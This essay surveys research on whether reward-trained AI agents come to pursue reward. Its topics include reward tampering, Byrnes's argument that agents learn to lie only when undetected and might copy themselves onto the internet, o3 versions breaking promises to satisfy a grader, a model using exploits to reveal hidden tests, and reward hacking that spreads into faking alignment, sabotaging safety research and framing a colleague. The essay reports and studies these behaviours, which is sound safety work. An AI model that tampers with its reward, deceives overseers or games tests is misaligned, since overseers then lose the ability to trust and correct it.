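Delaying the rating helps only if the harm appears before the user gives it. When Williams and colleagues' simulated users asked whether to try something dangerous, they acted on the advice before giving their later ratings. They enjoyed the experience at first, so these ratings rewarded the model for encouraging them. A rating given after years of smoking would be more informative than one given after the first cigarette, but it would come too late to train the model that gave the advice.

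## Do agents trained on rewards come to pursue the rewards themselves?

An assistant that falsely says it has booked a flight may have learned to pursue thumbs-up ratings, or the ratings may only have strengthened a habit of reporting success. Both explanations fit its behaviour as long as the rating buttons work as usual, but they predict different behaviour if the developer removes the buttons or the assistant finds a way to press them itself.

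### Taking over the reward key

Suppose the corridor robot can reach the key that its trainer presses to send +1. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to her earns 2.71 in discounted praise. Holding the key down earns 1 on every step forever, for a discounted total of 10. Even if the robot needs three unrewarded steps to reach the key, the total is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. A robot that maximises reward and knows about the key should therefore go to the key and hold it down.

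Researchers call this reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward. Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues study it in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using diagrams of what influences what. In a diagram of the robot's case, one path runs from its actions through the trainer's judgement to the key, and another runs straight from its actions to the key. Joe Carlsmith, in a report on AI systems that fake good behaviour, thinks that a model that seeks reward will plausibly try to seize control of the reward process if that would bring more reward.

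This argument describes what a capable reward maximiser would do, but it doesn't show that training with rewards produces one. An assistance game would remove the incentive to take the key, if the robot's model of the trainer is right.

### Reward as something that shapes the agent

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training with rewards will usually not produce an agent whose main goal is reward. He argued that a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment are about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish and carry it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but its decisions come from tendencies that concern rubbish, so it has no reason to press the button. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button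 would gradually turn it into a robot that presses the button and leaves rubbish on the floor.

COACH uses the trainer's feedback f to update the policy, but the policy itself takes only the state as input, so an agent can earn a great deal of praise without representing praise at all. VI-TAMER's planner, however, searches for the route with the most predicted praise, so Knox and Stone's frogs did pursue praise. Turner limited his main argument to algorithms that adjust a policy directly. Critics reply that a policy trained this way can itself learn to plan, and could then plan for reward.

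Another reply is that training selects for agents that earn high rewards. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward. He also points out that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making this their aim.

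Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because a language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore already reason about them, and rewards can strengthen that reasoning. But he distinguishes reward-seeking from most of the cheating that people have observed. For example, a model that writes the expected answers into its program has found an unintended way to pass the tests, but it is not necessarily pursuing the reward for passing.

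### Learning to avoid getting caught

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, discusses rewards that depend only on visible behaviour and its results, such as game scores or the scores a reward model gives a chatbot's answers. Such a reward can punish only the lies that the trainer or the reward model detects.

Suppose a lie earns +1 if the trainer misses it and −5 if she catches it, while honesty earns 0. She catches 90% of lies.

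| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always lie | −4.4 |
| Never lie | 0 |
| Lie only when she will miss it | +0.1 |

If she improves her detection to 99%, the last policy still scores highest, by 0.01. Byrnes expects an agent to start with borderline cases, such as not mentioning a small problem, and then move on to covering its tracks. He fears this will produce an AI that cooperates in the laboratory but would copy itself onto the internet if it were sure it could get away with it.

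A developer could set traps and punish the agent for falling into them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for failed escapes. If the guards disappear and the door is open, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't make him want to stay.

This argument holds even if the agent does not value reward. The agent might want to write a good scientific paper and have learned that it helps to break rules without being noticed. So Byrnes could be right about the danger even if Turner is right that reward rarely becomes the goal.

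The agent may also learn the simpler rule, "never lie", especially if the exception adds only 0.01 to the reward. Byrnes replies that game-playing programs already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding Pac-Man's ghosts except when they turn blue. His argument is mainly about future systems that get most of their ability from reinforcement learning, and he accepts that RLHF has not produced chatbots that want to launch coups. He is more worried about scaling up reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, since models trained that way have often lied and cheated.

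### What would tell the positions apart?

| Situation | Agent that pursues reward | Agent whose task habits reward has strengthened | Agent that has learned to avoid getting caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer is absent | Drops the task, unless something else supplies reward | Carries on with the task | Breaks rules that it kept while she watched |
| The signal and the task conflict | Follows the signal | Follows what it learned, which is often the task | Follows the signal wherever she can check |
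| The agent can alter the signal | Alters it | Leaves it alone or protects it | Alters it if this helps and nobody will notice |

These tests are harder to interpret than they appear in the table. An agent may behave well when alone because it suspects that someone is watching. And if an agent's learning algorithm keeps running after the trainer leaves, the lack of reward may train it to stop working, even if it never cared about the reward itself.

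### When the caregiver leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) simulated a learner whose caregiver leaves. The learner, trained with PPO, moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and had up to 20 steps to reach a green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, turning carried none, and the caregiver gave a reward of 0.4 for reaching the square. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, but the learner kept learning.

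Its success rate quickly fell to zero. We should expect this, because steps forward still carried a penalty and nothing offset it, so the best policy was now to stay put. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the agent had been pursuing. If the researchers had switched off learning when the caregiver left, the agent would have kept its habits.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the learner an internal reward model, a neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each state and action. The learner's total reward was

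U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

Here R_e is the penalty for moving, R_s is the caregiver's reward and R_i is the internal model's prediction. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after she leaves, when the prediction replaces her reward. With this addition, the learner kept reaching the square as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The learner could also keep learning in new surroundings. In another test, the caregiver taught it on grids with one obstacle, and it then practised alone on grids with five. Over ten runs, it did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. Its performance did not differ significantly from that of a learner that still received the caregiver's true rewards. In a third test, the caregiver rewarded the learner when another player reached a goal, which required the learner to move a boulder out of that player's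 way. The learner kept helping the other player after the caregiver left.

The internal model can be wrong, however. When the researchers trained it on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the caregiver left, but the learner reached fewer goals. Some learners went round in loops, as the frogs had, but they were now collecting praise they gave themselves.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner offer this as a model of how children keep their parents' values, but the study includes no children. The researchers also built the internal reward into the learner and told it when to switch to that reward, so the experiment doesn't show that agents develop one on their own. The caregiver rewarded only the final outcome. If she had praised the learner for moving the boulder, as a parent might, it could have learned to value moving boulders instead of helping.

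*Reward Function Design*, another essay by Byrnes, describes something similar in people. He suggests that we often imagine how others would see us and get a small reward from their imagined approval, which we feel as pride. Because this reward depends on a thought, it can apply to behaviour that nobody observes. Byrnes considers such rewards a possible solution to the problem with visible behaviour, but he does not yet have a design for an AI that uses them.

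### When the grader and the task disagree

Setting up a fair conflict between the reward signal and the task is difficult. If a capable model is told in a prompt that the user wants one thing and the grader another, it may recognise that it is being tested and choose whatever it expects the testers to approve of.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which an automatic grader preferred one kind of behaviour and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows how far the model follows the grader.

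The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to two unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3 model. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and had to break that promise to complete its work.

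| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version had become more sensitive to the grader in particular, not just better at acting on what it had read. In coding tests that set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against European law, the average difference changed comparatively little during training. The increase in sensitivity to the grader varied between tests. Neither version had received safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

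This is good evidence against the idea that reward teaches a model only task-related habits, but it does not show that the model values reward for its own sake. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, a model might also satisfy the grader to protect some other goal, and their test gives the same result in both cases.

### Models that reason about their graders

Models also mention graders in the reasoning they write before answering. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to elicit this, the two versions of o3 did so in 30% to 32% of cases. In one selected example, the user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the request showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the later version of o3 decided to satisfy the grader.

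Højmark and colleagues also review Anthropic's reports on its own models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and adjusted their answers accordingly. A monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned it. When researchers suppressed an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that the representation had been helping it earn reward. Højmark and colleagues also cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

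A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence on its own than the experiments that change the model's beliefs or internal activity, because those experiments show whether the grader affects what the model does. A model that writes "This will get a higher reward" might be stating a goal, or it might loosely mean "this will work". It may also have picked up the phrase from articles about AI.

*Physics of RL* suggests one reason this kind of reasoning might spread. A trick for one type of task earns reward only on that type, while working out what the grader wants can help on all of them. In the paper's simple mathematical model, more varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, even if such reasoning was rare at first. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that the assumptions behind this hypothesis also make related goals plausible, so evidence that a model pays attention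 to how it is evaluated does not establish that it is pursuing reward.

### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that reward hacking can affect behaviour far from the original task. They trained models in programming environments that were vulnerable to cheating and came from Anthropic's real training process. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also faked good behaviour, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

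Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and their instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then put the model in situations unrelated to programming tests. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law.

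Misconduct rose at about the point in training when the model began to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to cheat. One explanation is that the model had read many texts in which AIs that cheat are also dangerous in other ways, so rewards for cheating strengthened that whole character, including its other dangerous behavior.

### The same reward with permission

If that explanation is right, changing what the cheating means should change what the model learns from it. Inoculation prompting tests this by giving the model an instruction during training that requests or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leaving the instruction out afterwards. MacDiarmid's team found this method the most reliable remedy they tried for the spread of misconduct.

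In their version, Jose and Stastny told the models that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never cheated. The tests, the reward and the cheating were the same as before, and only the instruction's description of the cheating had changed.

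The same reward can teach different lessons depending on what the trainer has said, much as "good" was ambiguous in the corridor example. If she forbids cheating and then rewards it, the learner has evidence that she doesn't mean what she says, or that she likes rule-breakers. If she has said that cheating is fine in this exercise, the learner can infer almost nothing from the same reward about how to behave elsewhere. A designer who wants feedback to teach the right lesson therefore has to consider how the learner will interpret it, as well as which behaviour it rewards.

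The instruction can work without a language model reasoning this through. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, propose a mechanism based on surprise, which they studied by training models to imitate examples. In the simplest case, every example answered a math question in Spanish and capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" preceded the examples, the model later answered in English, often in capitals.

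This might work as follows in a model that chooses between English and Spanish, with a single number for its preference. Each Spanish example changes that number in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already gives to Spanish. This factor is 0.99 when p is 0.01, but only 0.1 if the instruction has raised p to 0.9. Because the instruction already makes Spanish likely, training changes the model's general habits less.

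In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) similarly hypothesise that a model asked for a behaviour during training does not learn to produce it unasked. They recommend testing instructions before training and choosing the one that best brings out the behaviour.

### Is the misconduct gone or only hidden?

The model may instead learn to misbehave only when the instruction is present. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke attribute part of the benefit to this, in work cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), since a model can learn to link a behaviour to any fixed instruction used during training. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Tan and colleagues found that an instruction with similar wording but no mention of the unwanted behaviour did not protect a model trained on insecure code.

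But *Conditional misalignment* (2026), as Africa and Holmes summarise it, found that statements resembling the training instruction can bring the hidden misconduct back, even when they mean the opposite. Africa and Holmes tested a version of inoculation that also includes examples of good behaviour. In the tests that could reveal a difference, models gave misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time when a user typed the original instruction.

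The researchers replaced the instruction with an invented word that users cannot type, and removed the word after training. The rate fell to at most 8%. The method did not work for sycophancy or harassment, and the researchers conclude that it hides behaviour without deleting it. An attacker with access to a model's internal numbers could still restore much of the misconduct in one of the three models tested, and about half as much in another.

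Results for reinforcement learning are also mixed. Africa and Holmes cite a study that found only partial protection against reward hacking, and Jose and Stastny mention a replication by the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit. Anthropic still used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving permission in advance. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had received no permission.

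The documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct that they were supposed to break. They were able to create a new link. When documents associated reward hackers with a particular style of moral reasoning, models adopted that style after learning to cheat. The experiment used one model and far less text than its original training, so a larger effort might work. But a developer who had only asked the model what it thought of reward hacking would have expected the permission to work.
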